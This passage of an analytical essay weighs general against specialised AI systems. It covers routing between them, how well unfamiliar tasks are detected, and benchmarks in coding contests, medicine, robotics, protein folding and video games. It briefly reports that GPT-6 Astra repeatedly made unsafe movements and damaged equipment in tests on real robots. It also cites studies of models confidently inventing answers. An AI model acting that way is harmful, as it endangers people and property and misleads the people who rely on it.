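The most explicit recent proposal, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), argues that most of an agent's calls to a language model are narrow and repetitive, so small models should handle them by default. The agent would use a large model only when it needs general reasoning or open-ended conversation. The paper defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

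Small models are attractive mainly because they cost less to run. According to the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also fine-tune a small model in a few GPU-hours. A small model trained to produce a single output format may be less likely to break the software that reads its answers than a large one that can produce many formats.

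The paper estimates how many calls small specialised models could take over in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Calls that small models could handle | Work that might still need a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | System design, planning and debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps and long conversations |
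| Cradle | Operates software through the screen | 70% | Changing interfaces and unexpected errors |

If a large model costs 20 times as much per call, these changes would cut the bill by roughly 38% to 67%. The percentages are based on judgements about what each agent does, not on replacing the calls and measuring performance. Still, some of the remaining work, such as handling unexpected errors, is the kind that should need a general model if the argument is right.

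The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for the most challenging cases, such as safety-critical judgements or combining information from very long texts. But challenging tasks aren't always unfamiliar. A long contract of a standard type may be difficult to analyse, while a new file format may be easy to read once someone has worked it out. A system that assigns tasks by difficulty alone could send the contract to the large model and leave the file with a small model that misreads it.

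El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a political version of the idea, called subsidiarity. This principle, inspired by Catholic social teaching, gives each problem to the lowest level of public authority that can deal with it. They mention subsidiarity because it resembles limiting what each software module can do, and don't propose it as a design for AI systems.

Their comparison with medicine suggests how to limit a generalist's permissions. No one would give a general practitioner more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on an eye. Similarly, a general model could examine an unfamiliar problem and refer it to a specialist without having every specialist's permissions.

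### From first encounter to routine

A problem might move from the general part of a system to a specialised part. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to record payments it owes to suppliers, and an invoice arrives in a layout that none of the agent's tools can read.

The agent's general model can read the invoice and each later one in that layout directly, using 20 units of computation per invoice. Or the agent could use 200 units to write and test a program that reads each invoice with 1 unit, which takes less computation overall if at least 11 more are coming. If the agent can't predict how many will come, it can read the first ten directly and write the program when the eleventh arrives. It will then never use more than about twice the computation it would have used if it had known the number in advance.

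The agent also has to record when to use the program. Following Soar's method, it would list the facts its solution relied on, such as the supplier, the currency and the fact that the document requests a payment. If it records only the supplier, it may later use the program on a credit note and enter a refund as a payment.

An independent check can catch some of these mistakes. For instance, the program could add up the items on each invoice and return the document to the general model if they don't match the total. If the supplier redesigns its invoices, they will probably fail this check, and the general model will have to solve the problem again. The credit note would pass, though, because its items do add up.

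Some repeated work varies too much for a fixed program. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* sets out a way to train a small model for it:

1. Log the agent's calls to the large model and the responses.
2. Remove sensitive information.
3. Group similar calls to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on examples of that task, perhaps by training it to imitate the large model.
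6. Retrain it periodically on new data, along with the router.

The paper's rule of thumb is to collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A company that meets a task ten times a month would need more than 80 years to collect 10,000, while a thousand such companies could do it in a month by pooling their data. Many tasks will therefore be too common to count as unfamiliar but too rare for a model of their own. If such a task is regular enough, a program is a better solution. Otherwise, the general model has to keep doing it.

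### What detection errors do to the score

The coverage example gives an idea of how well a system has to recognise unfamiliar tasks. Suppose specialists cover a share c = 0.8 of incoming tasks. As before, a specialist scores s = 0.95 on its own task and f = 0.10 on anything else, and the generalist scores g = 0.80 on everything. A detector passes a share d of the unfamiliar tasks to the generalist, along with a share a of the familiar ones by mistake. If the remaining familiar tasks all reach the right specialist, the average score is:

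c[(1 − a)s + a·g] + (1 − c)[d·g + (1 − d)f]

With a = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the combination scores about 0.84. The generalist alone scores 0.80 and the specialists alone score 0.78, so the combination does better than either, even though the detector misses half the unfamiliar tasks. A perfect detector would raise the score to 0.92.

For these values of c, s, g and f, the formula simplifies to:

0.78 + 0.14d − 0.12a

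If a stays at 0.1, the combination loses its advantage over the generalist when d falls below about 0.23. A detector that chooses at random passes on the same share of both kinds of task, so d equals a. The combination then scores between 0.78 and 0.80, which is never better than the generalist alone.

The required value of d depends heavily on how common unfamiliar tasks are. With a still at 0.1, the combination needs a detector at least this good:

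| Share of tasks that are familiar | d needed to beat the generalist alone | d needed to beat the specialists alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 2% |
| 70% | 55% | 5% |
| 80% | 23% | 9% |
| 90% | Any | 19% |
| 95% | Any | 41% |
| 99% | Any | Impossible |

A detector that misses many unfamiliar tasks does a lot of damage when such tasks are common, but false alarms are the main problem when they are very rare. If 99% of tasks are familiar and d is 0.5, about 95% of the tasks that reach the generalist are familiar ones that a specialist would have done better. A builder in that position should reduce false alarms first, or use only the specialists unless failures on unfamiliar tasks do unusual damage.

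If the generalist scores only 0.40 on unfamiliar tasks, the combination scores about 0.80 overall, the specialists 0.78 and the generalist 0.72. The combination is still the best, but its lead over the specialists is now small.

### Problems that only look familiar

Recent tests suggest that language models are often poor at recognising what they don't know. In an experiment described in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four families reported moderate confidence in their correct answers and high confidence in invented ones.

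The statistic used to measure this, AUC, is the probability (ignoring ties) that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen invented one. Random ratings would give 0.5, but these models scored between 0.28 and 0.36.

A system that handed off tasks when a model reported low confidence could therefore do worse than one with no detector. If it handed off half of the familiar tasks and only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, it would score about 0.73. Reversing the signal might help, but only if the same pattern held on new tasks. The experiment also tested invented facts, which are related to unfamiliar tasks but not the same.

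*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices. The model made both errors in the formula, confidently inventing answers when it should have been cautious and refusing to answer unnecessarily. Its confident mistakes looked the same as its confident correct answers, and no signal that took little compute to get from a single response could separate them. Generating several responses and checking whether they agreed did work.

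Running the small model repeatedly makes detection more expensive, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on small models being cheap. If a large model costs 20 times as much as a small one, running the small model ten times on every task costs half as much as running the large model once, before the system has passed any tasks on. Repeated answers also don't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

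Some problems closely resemble ones a model has practised but need a different response. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 mathematics problems into 4,473 altered versions and gave them to four models. Most types of change, such as rewording a problem or adding irrelevant facts, left the correct answer the same. Another type made the problem impossible to answer, so the model should have declined. All four models were consistently weak on problems with impossible premises and on those with conflicting instructions.

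One example of an impossible problem is to work out how many loaves a baker has left after starting with 12, baking no more and selling 15. It looks like ordinary subtraction, so a detector that relies on appearance would leave it with the arithmetic specialist.

An average value of d can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the unfamiliar tasks that look strange and 10% of those that look familiar. If the two kinds are equally common, d is 0.5. If 90% of unfamiliar tasks look familiar, d falls to 0.18 and the combination does slightly worse than the generalist alone. A builder who tests a detector only on obviously strange inputs could greatly overestimate d.

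Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that part of the problem comes from how developers train and test models. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model gains by guessing even when it is only 10% likely to be right. They want the creators of widely used tests to change the scoring. For example, if a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would help only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. On this account, developers could improve detection by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty.

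Builders can also use evidence other than a model's confidence, such as a program failing its tests, a robot's gripper meeting more resistance than expected, or a system's policies disagreeing, as in ExpGen. These methods work best when a failure is easy to observe and does little harm. A robot can safely try to lift a stuck lid, but it should confirm that a tablet is the right one before its owner takes it.

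### Surprises during routine work

A task can also become unfamiliar after a specialist has started it. A robot on its daily job of folding towels might find a hearing aid wrapped in one of them. A detector that checks only the original request would not detect this change.

Suppose a routine job has ten steps, and each has a 2% chance of involving something unfamiliar. About 18% of jobs will then include at least one unfamiliar step. The system could run a detector on every step, but the false alarms would add up. If the detector wrongly stops 10% of ordinary steps, it will interrupt about 65% of ordinary jobs. Even if it wrongly stops only 1% of steps, it will interrupt nearly 10% of them.

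Soar checks for an impasse at every decision, so it can switch to general reasoning mid-task. It stops that reasoning if the situation changes and a rule can make the decision. Some impasses are false alarms, in which the chosen action is working but takes a long time. Soar usually responds to these by waiting, which uses few resources.

The general part also needs a record of what has already happened. In Soar, the general reasoning takes place in the separate workspace, which can read everything in the original workspace but must send any commands to the robot's motors through it. In a modular system without shared memory, the general part may have no record of which room the hearing aid came from.

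Specialists could instead draw on broader knowledge while they work. Drexler gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A driving system trained only on roads may handle it badly, while one that uses a separate, more general model of human behaviour could predict that the child will run after the ball. Some general capability would then be used during routine tasks as well as when new tasks arrive.

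### When the boundary moves

The set of familiar tasks shifts as a system learns and the world changes. If new specialists raise coverage from 80% to 90%, the combination's score rises from 0.84 to 0.89. If changes in the world instead reduce coverage to 70%, the score falls to 0.79, just below that of the generalist alone.

Suppose that each month 5% of the familiar tasks change so much that their specialists no longer work, while the generalist turns 20% of the unfamiliar tasks into familiar ones. Coverage will settle at 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. If the 5% rate doubles to 10%, coverage will settle at about 67% and the score at 0.77.

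Detection then matters even more than the original formula suggests, because the generalist can't create a specialist for a task it never receives. With d = 0.5, the generalist receives half of the unfamiliar tasks and turns 40% of those, or 20% of all unfamiliar tasks, into familiar ones each month. If d falls to 0.1, the share of all unfamiliar tasks that become familiar each month drops to 4%. Coverage eventually falls to about 44% and the average score to 0.51.

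A changed task can be especially hard to detect because it may look almost the same as before. If a supplier starts writing the month before the day, 3 April becomes 4/3 instead of 3/4, and the old program will record it as 4 March without any sign of an error. Regular retraining can keep specialists up to date only if someone notices that their answers are wrong. As a precaution, the builders can have the generalist repeat a small random sample of routine work and then investigate any disagreements.

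### Whether the specialists are still worth keeping

A general model that can handle unfamiliar tasks may also be good at routine work. If so, the system may not need specialists except to save money. Suppose the generalist improves until it scores 0.95 on every task, the same as a specialist. With the earlier detector, the combination now scores about 0.87, because specialists still attempt half of the unfamiliar tasks. The generalist alone scores 0.95, so the detection errors are now a reason to remove the specialists.

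*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* considers a related objection, that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. It mainly replies that developers can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough for a particular task. It adds that agents usually break complicated problems into simple steps, which leaves little use for deeper understanding. That reply is convincing for steps such as filling in a standard form, but weaker for unfamiliar problems, where working out the right steps may be the hardest part.

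The growing breadth of single models also weakens part of Drexler's case. In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Large language models now translate, write software and answer medical questions, so one model can cover a very wide range of tasks. There are still reasons to keep development separate from finished services, such as being able to test a service before its release.

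Cost is still a strong reason to keep specialists for work of modest value. If a specialist costs 1 unit per task and the generalist costs 20, the combination costs about 4.4 units, because it passes 18% of tasks to the generalist. Compared with using the generalist for every task, this saves about 15.6 units per task but lowers the average score by 0.085. If scores are treated as success rates, the saving is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about 180 units. A company might therefore use specialists to sort advertising emails and the generalist to check prescriptions.

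These figures leave out the cost of building specialised models and keeping them available. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* acknowledges that such models are harder to keep busy than a general one that serves all kinds of requests, and treats the overall economics as unsettled. A small model that costs a twentieth as much to run saves nothing if its server is busy only 5% of the time while the large model's server is always busy.

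## General and specialised systems compared on known tasks

Specialists are easiest to justify if they do clearly better than a generalist on the tasks their builders planned for. In the coverage example, the generalist scores 0.15 lower on those tasks. That figure is invented, but researchers have measured gaps in programming, medicine, robotics and protein structure. Specialists win by a very large margin in some of these comparisons and lose in others.

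To measure how much generality itself reduces performance, a researcher would need two systems with the same training data, computing budget, starting model, tools and human effort, differing only in the range of tasks they were prepared for. Published comparisons rarely come close to this. Most test whichever systems are available, so the better performer may simply be newer or better funded.

### Programming contests

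OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer than most. OpenAI started with o1, a general reasoning model, and adapted it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adapted system, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming problems and a selection strategy that people designed by hand. For each part of a problem it wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs. OpenAI later tested an early version of o3, a newer general model, without this strategy. The ratings below are for simulated contests from the website Codeforces:

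| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The systems in the first four rows share a base model, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what specialising added. It added 541 points, about three-quarters from the hand-built strategy and the rest from training. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a system with that lead would beat its rival about 96% of the time. However, the specialised system used more computing, both for its extra training and to write many programs for each problem.

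o3 then beat the full o1-ioi system by another 510 points. This looks like a win for general methods over specialised ones, but o3 was also a stronger model that had used far more computing in training. Without any contest strategy, moving from o1 to o3 added 1,051 points. The cost of generality would be the gap between o3 and a version of o3 specialised for contests, and OpenAI reports no such version. What the ratings do establish is that a better general model can overtake a specialised version of its predecessor.

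The general model o3 also learned part of the hand-built strategy in training, though OpenAI had not designed it in. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared its answers with those of the original, faster program.

The results at the olympiad were similar. Limited to 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, while submissions chosen at random from the same programs would have averaged 156. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems under the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to write.

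o1-ioi's largest single gain on Codeforces, 285 points, came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. That works only when someone supplies tests. OpenAI also used HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects that has no public tests, so this filter would have been useless there. A specialist's advantage can therefore depend on the format of a task as well as its subject.

Specialising still helps developers who don't have the strongest model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025 by combining gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a selection strategy much like OpenAI's. In September 2026, eighteen months after o3's results, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* described a full programme of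 specialised training for contests, from collecting problems to reinforcement learning, followed by repeated correction of each answer.

### Medical questions

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that specialised models with only 345 million parameters, trained on hospital notes, did substantially better on clinical text than much larger general models. But the researchers also fine-tuned the small models on labelled examples of each task, while the general models only saw examples in a prompt, so the specialised models had an advantage in both data and human tuning.

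Two studies from June 2026 disagree about whether this is still true. In *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared three general models with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results on MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians:

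| System | Type | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also judged answers to 100 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system had written each answer. They again rated the general models higher than the clinical products, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

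Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had requested access to its software to build a competing product. UpToDate objected that the sample was too small and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. Oermann stands by the results. The journal's own reviewers raised the most serious technical problem, that general models may have trained on the answers to public test questions, so the researchers added the 100 real questions.

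The second study had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and tied in the rest. Averaged over all three general models, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. The general models could search the web, but the researchers did little to adapt the models' prompts to clinical work.

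OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors, but had no part in the statistical analysis. Only about 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. Doctors without an account preferred OpenEvidence by 23 points on accuracy, compared with 34 points among existing users, who might be expected to favour its style.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, while the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably send each system the kinds of question it handles well, so each study's questions favoured the system that won. Adam Rodman, a doctor quoted by Spichak, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

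That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench. Doctors in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence's answers to a sample of those questions by 14 points on accuracy, while the *Nature Medicine* study's panel of AI graders put it far behind. AI graders can be biased, and GPT-5.5 scored its own answers especially generously. But when Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. The *Nature Medicine* study scored each answer separately, whereas Feng and colleagues' study compared answers side by side, and this difference in method may matter more than who did the grading.

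Neither study isolates the effect of specialising a model, because the makers of clinical products don't publish what their systems contain. OpenEvidence, for example, might be using a general model alongside a medical search engine. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* doesn't isolate the effect either, because the medical and general models it tested also differed in age and scale of training. Apart from MedGemma-27B, the medical models did no better than several general ones, but the paper warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work.

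*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* offers a cleaner comparison between MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, and general Gemma 3 models of the same size. MedGemma was only slightly worse on general tests, so medical training reduced its breadth very little. On medical images, it also beat much larger general models.

### Robots

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compares one shared robot policy with a bank of policies trained on subsets of the same 100 simulated household tasks. All the policies have the same basic design. Each configuration had ten attempts at each task:

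| Configuration | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 27.2% | 70 |
| Bank of specialised policies | 40.6% | 80 |
| Bank with a general coordinator and learned corrections | 45.4% | 88 |

The bank's lead of 13.4 points is close to the 15 points in the coverage example, but AutoLab doesn't attribute the whole lead to specialisation. The researchers also chose the best saved version of the policy for each task, along with settings such as how many movements to make before looking again. They say comparisons with matched computing and parameter counts are still to be done.

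The bank also had a perfect router, because a fixed list matched each task to a policy. A robot in a home would have to identify the task itself. If the wrong policy always failed and the shared policy did equally well on every task, the router would have to send at least 67% of tasks to the right specialist for the bank to keep outperforming the shared policy.

These specialists also performed best when they were trained from a generalist robot policy. On a set of 12 tasks, a policy that started from a general vision-language model succeeded in 13% of attempts, while one that started from a robot policy pretrained on all 100 tasks succeeded in 40%. The second policy had more training in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of broader training from that of more computing.

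The coordinator in the last row of the table is a general model that watches the robot and suggests a correction when something goes wrong. In the benchmark's official hidden test, AutoLab had to use a much smaller coordinator because of memory limits, and it added only about 1 point. The smaller model was worse at deciding when to step in and sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily, and such false alarms make a combined system less useful.

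A general language model can also control a robot directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for two simulated arms, with no training for the purpose. On the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, it ranked above all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. Those policies are specialised in controlling robots, though most can do many different chores. The best of them, DM0.5, succeeded on very different tasks:

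| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while every robot policy succeeded in less than 5%. But Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for G0.5. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one. A router that sent each kind of task to the better of Astra and DM0.5 would have averaged about 29% success, so the two would be more useful together than alone.

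The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Astra received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, and nobody reran the robot policies with the same information. Some dangers also don't show up in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tests a general model combined with a specialised one. Astra directed π0.5, an earlier robot model from Physical Intelligence, and decided when to take over. π0.5 supplied 86% of the control steps. Out of 100 points, the pair scored 64 on building a tower, compared with 12 for Astra alone, and 100 on folding clothes, compared with 40. Astra alone did better at sorting objects by type, scoring 100 to the pair's 71. Each system had only five attempts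 per task, and the version of π0.5 used had already been trained on these tasks, which gave the pair a data advantage over Astra alone.

### Protein structure

The gap is widest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a test reported in *Calpha* (2026), four leading chat models had to write out the position of each amino acid without using tools. Researchers measure such predictions with the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and usually above 0.5 if the overall shape is right. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, compared with about 0.14 for a random chain of points.

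AlphaFold's predictions are often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. CASP is a regular experiment in which research groups predict the structures of selected proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the latest round, the groups collectively found the basic shape of every protein domain tested. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) reports that AlphaFold and its variants dominate most areas of CASP. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that a general system won't match AlphaFold unless it develops specialised parts.

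AlphaFold's successors are also specialised. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three newer models, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, did better than AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind Bio sells access to models of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. Whether or not the ranking has changed, no general model is among the leaders.

AlphaFold also compares the protein with related sequences from other organisms, which contain clues about which parts touch. A chat model with only the sequence and its memory lacks that evidence. The project behind *Calpha* aims to build structure prediction into a general language model by adding a component that turns the model's internal activity into coordinates. If such a model matched AlphaFold, that would suggest that chat models fail because they lack suitable data and outputs, rather than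 because they are general.

The ban on tools also matters, because a general model that could run AlphaFold would match its accuracy just by passing on the sequence. It would then need to assess whether the prediction was reliable and what it implied. There is some evidence that general models can help with this assessment. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), leading models scored well above chance at tasks such as finding known functional regions and spotting mutations that stop an enzyme from working. However, the paper didn't compare them with specialised software, and their answers included invented details worded as confidently as correct ones.

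### Unequal budgets

Computing budgets are the hardest thing to match between systems, partly because there are several kinds. On a subset of 50 tasks, AutoLab's bank used 25 saved policies and succeeded in 37.4% of attempts, while the shared policy succeeded in 25.6%. Only one policy from the bank runs at a time, so the bank needs no more computing per movement than the shared policy. But it needs far more storage, and if each of the 25 policies had as much training as the shared policy, the bank's training budget was 25 times as large.

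Whether that would account for its lead depends on how much the shared policy would gain from more training. Suppose each doubling of training removes a fixed share of the remaining failures:

| Failures removed by each doubling | Training the shared policy needs to match the bank |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 times as much |
| 5% | 10 times as much |
| 3% | 51 times as much |

With 25 times the training, the shared policy would overtake the bank in the first two cases but still trail it in the third. Without a measurement of this rate, the bank's lead is good evidence that a builder with plenty of computing can benefit from training several policies, but weak evidence that narrow training is a better use of a fixed budget.

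Choosing among saved policies can also exaggerate a lead. If a researcher tries five policies ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 40%, the best of the five will average about 58% in those trials by luck. AutoLab avoided the simplest form of this error by fixing its choices before the final evaluation, but a choice can still suit the particular rooms and objects in a public test. In the benchmark's hidden test, AutoLab's entry without a coordinator succeeded in 31% of attempts. If that entry used the bank, its public score of 40.6% was somewhat inflated.

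Limits on how a system is used can affect its score as much as training does. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, but 362 when OpenAI let it submit all 10,000 programs. It trailed o3 by 183 points with the lower limit and by 34 with the higher one. With 50 submissions, it had written many of the right programs but failed to select them. A contest with a strict limit tests both writing and selecting programs, while a company that can check every program automatically may care only about the writing.

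### Data, cost and dates

In these comparisons, general models do best on tasks that are well covered by their ordinary training data, such as programming and medical exams, while specialists do best on tasks that require coordinates or precise movements, which web text seldom contains. The RoboDojo results show the same pattern, with Astra strong at following unusual instructions and weak at fine control. Missing data may therefore explain much of the generalists' shortfall. Negative transfer could still explain part of the gap between AutoLab's shared policy and its bank, since both trained on robot data.

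Even where a general model is more accurate, a specialised one can be better value. The smallest MedGemma model cost a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in its comparison. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot experiment in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. That might be acceptable for a one-off task, such as assembling an unusual part, but not for a repeated one, such as folding every towel in a hotel.

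Rankings also go out of date quickly. On RoboDojo, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts and ranked 33rd of 43 systems. Its successor, Astra, ranked first with the same controls. This is the clearest reversal since 2024, because the tasks and the rival policies stayed the same. The medical studies may also be out of date, because they tested models that developers have since replaced. OpenEvidence doesn't number its versions, so nobody can say which version the doctors preferred.

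Leet and colleagues tracked this progress by giving nine general models the same six tasks on a real two-armed robot. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days, and the lowest cost of completing a step fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. The leading models scored 45% to 48%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks and a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The test included no specialised policy, so the results don't show how far general models still trail specialised ones. Scores can't keep doubling for long, because doubling 48% once would bring it close to the maximum of 100%.

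Builders can improve a specialist by rebuilding it from a newer general model, as OpenAI did when it made o1-ioi from o1. A builder choosing a system today should therefore compare the newest general model with a specialist made from it. The closest examples here are o1 with o1-ioi and Gemma 3 with MedGemma, and in both pairs specialising was worthwhile for the intended tasks.

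## Tests on tasks unknown to the builders

A comparison on planned tasks leaves out the case that matters most to the hedging argument, a task that nobody prepared for. This case is awkward to test because someone has to choose the test tasks, and builders who find out what they are can prepare for them.

Organisers can keep tasks unknown in several ways. They can collect finished programs and run them on games that only the organisers have seen. They can test a robot in homes that were not in its training data, as Figure did with its bed-making robots. They can also set problems that nobody has solved, so no system can have memorised the answers.

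Some test tasks are kept more secret than others. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of its ARC-AGI-3 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. This carries a small risk of a leak, because the model makers' computers receive each game as the model plays it. The Foundation keeps the other 55 for its competition, and only a few partners have access to them. Outside researchers often have only the public games to work with. *VISTA* (2026), for example, uses them to test software that helps models reason about what they see. The Foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on those games.

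### Portfolios and single methods on unseen games

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competitions, which began in 2014, came close to a direct contest between modular and single-method designs. Most earlier contests used one game each. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a car-racing contest in which entries got faster over the years by adding more and more engineering that was useful only for that game. To prevent this, GVGAI's organisers designed new games for every contest and ran each program on them after the deadline.

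The games are simple two-dimensional puzzles and arcade games. Their rules are written in a shared language and list the objects, what happens when two objects collide, and how the game ends. A program never sees these rules, but in the planning contests it gets a simulator, so it can try out moves on a copy of the game before making one. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Because every game draws on the same types of object and collision, a new game is mostly a new combination of known parts.

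Some entrants used a portfolio, which holds several methods and a rule for choosing among them. It is a small modular system with a router. The most successful one, YOLOBOT, starts by searching for a winning sequence of moves, which works well if the game involves no chance. If the game turns out to be random, it switches to Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and favours the moves that did well on average. The winners of the planning contests from 2014 to 2018 had these designs:

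| Winner's design | Single-player contests | Two-player contests |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio with a rule for choosing | 5 | 0 |
| One algorithm that blends several techniques | 1 | 3 |
| One tree-search method | 2 | 1 |

YOLOBOT had four of the portfolios' five wins in single-player games, so the table partly reflects the strength of one program rather than of portfolios in general. Its router also had an easy task, because a program with a simulator can find out whether a game is random by making the same moves twice and comparing the results. Return42, the other winning portfolio, chose its method on the same basis. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) notes that such programs rely heavily on identifying the type of game correctly. Routers had less information in two-player games, where the organisers didn't even disclose whether the other player was an opponent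 or a partner. YOLOBOT entered those contests too and switched methods in the same way, but never won one.

The scoring rule favours consistent programs. In each game, the best program gets 25 points, the second 18 and the third 15, and so on down to 1 point for tenth place. Over ten games, a program that always comes third gets 150 points, while one that wins five games and finishes outside the top ten in the other five gets 125. A builder who wants to avoid bad failures might want a rule like this, but a different rule could have produced different winners.

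Holding several methods in reserve made sense because improving a single method had limited effect. Perez-Liebana and colleagues review dozens of attempts to improve Monte Carlo tree search, most of which helped in some games and not in others. One researcher gave the basic method up to 30 times as much computing, and its results improved only slightly, through fewer losses rather than more wins. The difficulty came from the variety of the games as well as the short time limit. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* describes a portfolio that made a finer choice of methods. The portfolio predicted which of seven programs would suit each game, and it outperformed the winners of the 2014 and 2015 competitions.

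Small differences in score between these game-playing programs are weak evidence that one is better than another. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) examines 2015 results for 23 programs on 49 games, where each program attempted each game 25 times. If a program wins half the time, 25 attempts measure its success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Random items and enemy behaviour also make results on many of the games noisy, according to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025).

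The portfolio's success also depended on the simulator. YOLOBOT did poorly when its developers adapted it for a contest without one, in which programs had to learn by playing. They blamed the collision model they had written as a replacement. Both of the portfolio's methods relied on the simulator, so choosing between them helped little without it.

A later learning contest shows how narrow learned skill can be, even for the mildest kind of unknown task. In 2018 the organisers published two levels of each game for training and kept three secret. For comparison, they ran a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method, and OLETS, a planning program that had the simulator. These are the scores on the secret levels of the first game:

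| Program | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained on levels 1 and 2 | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
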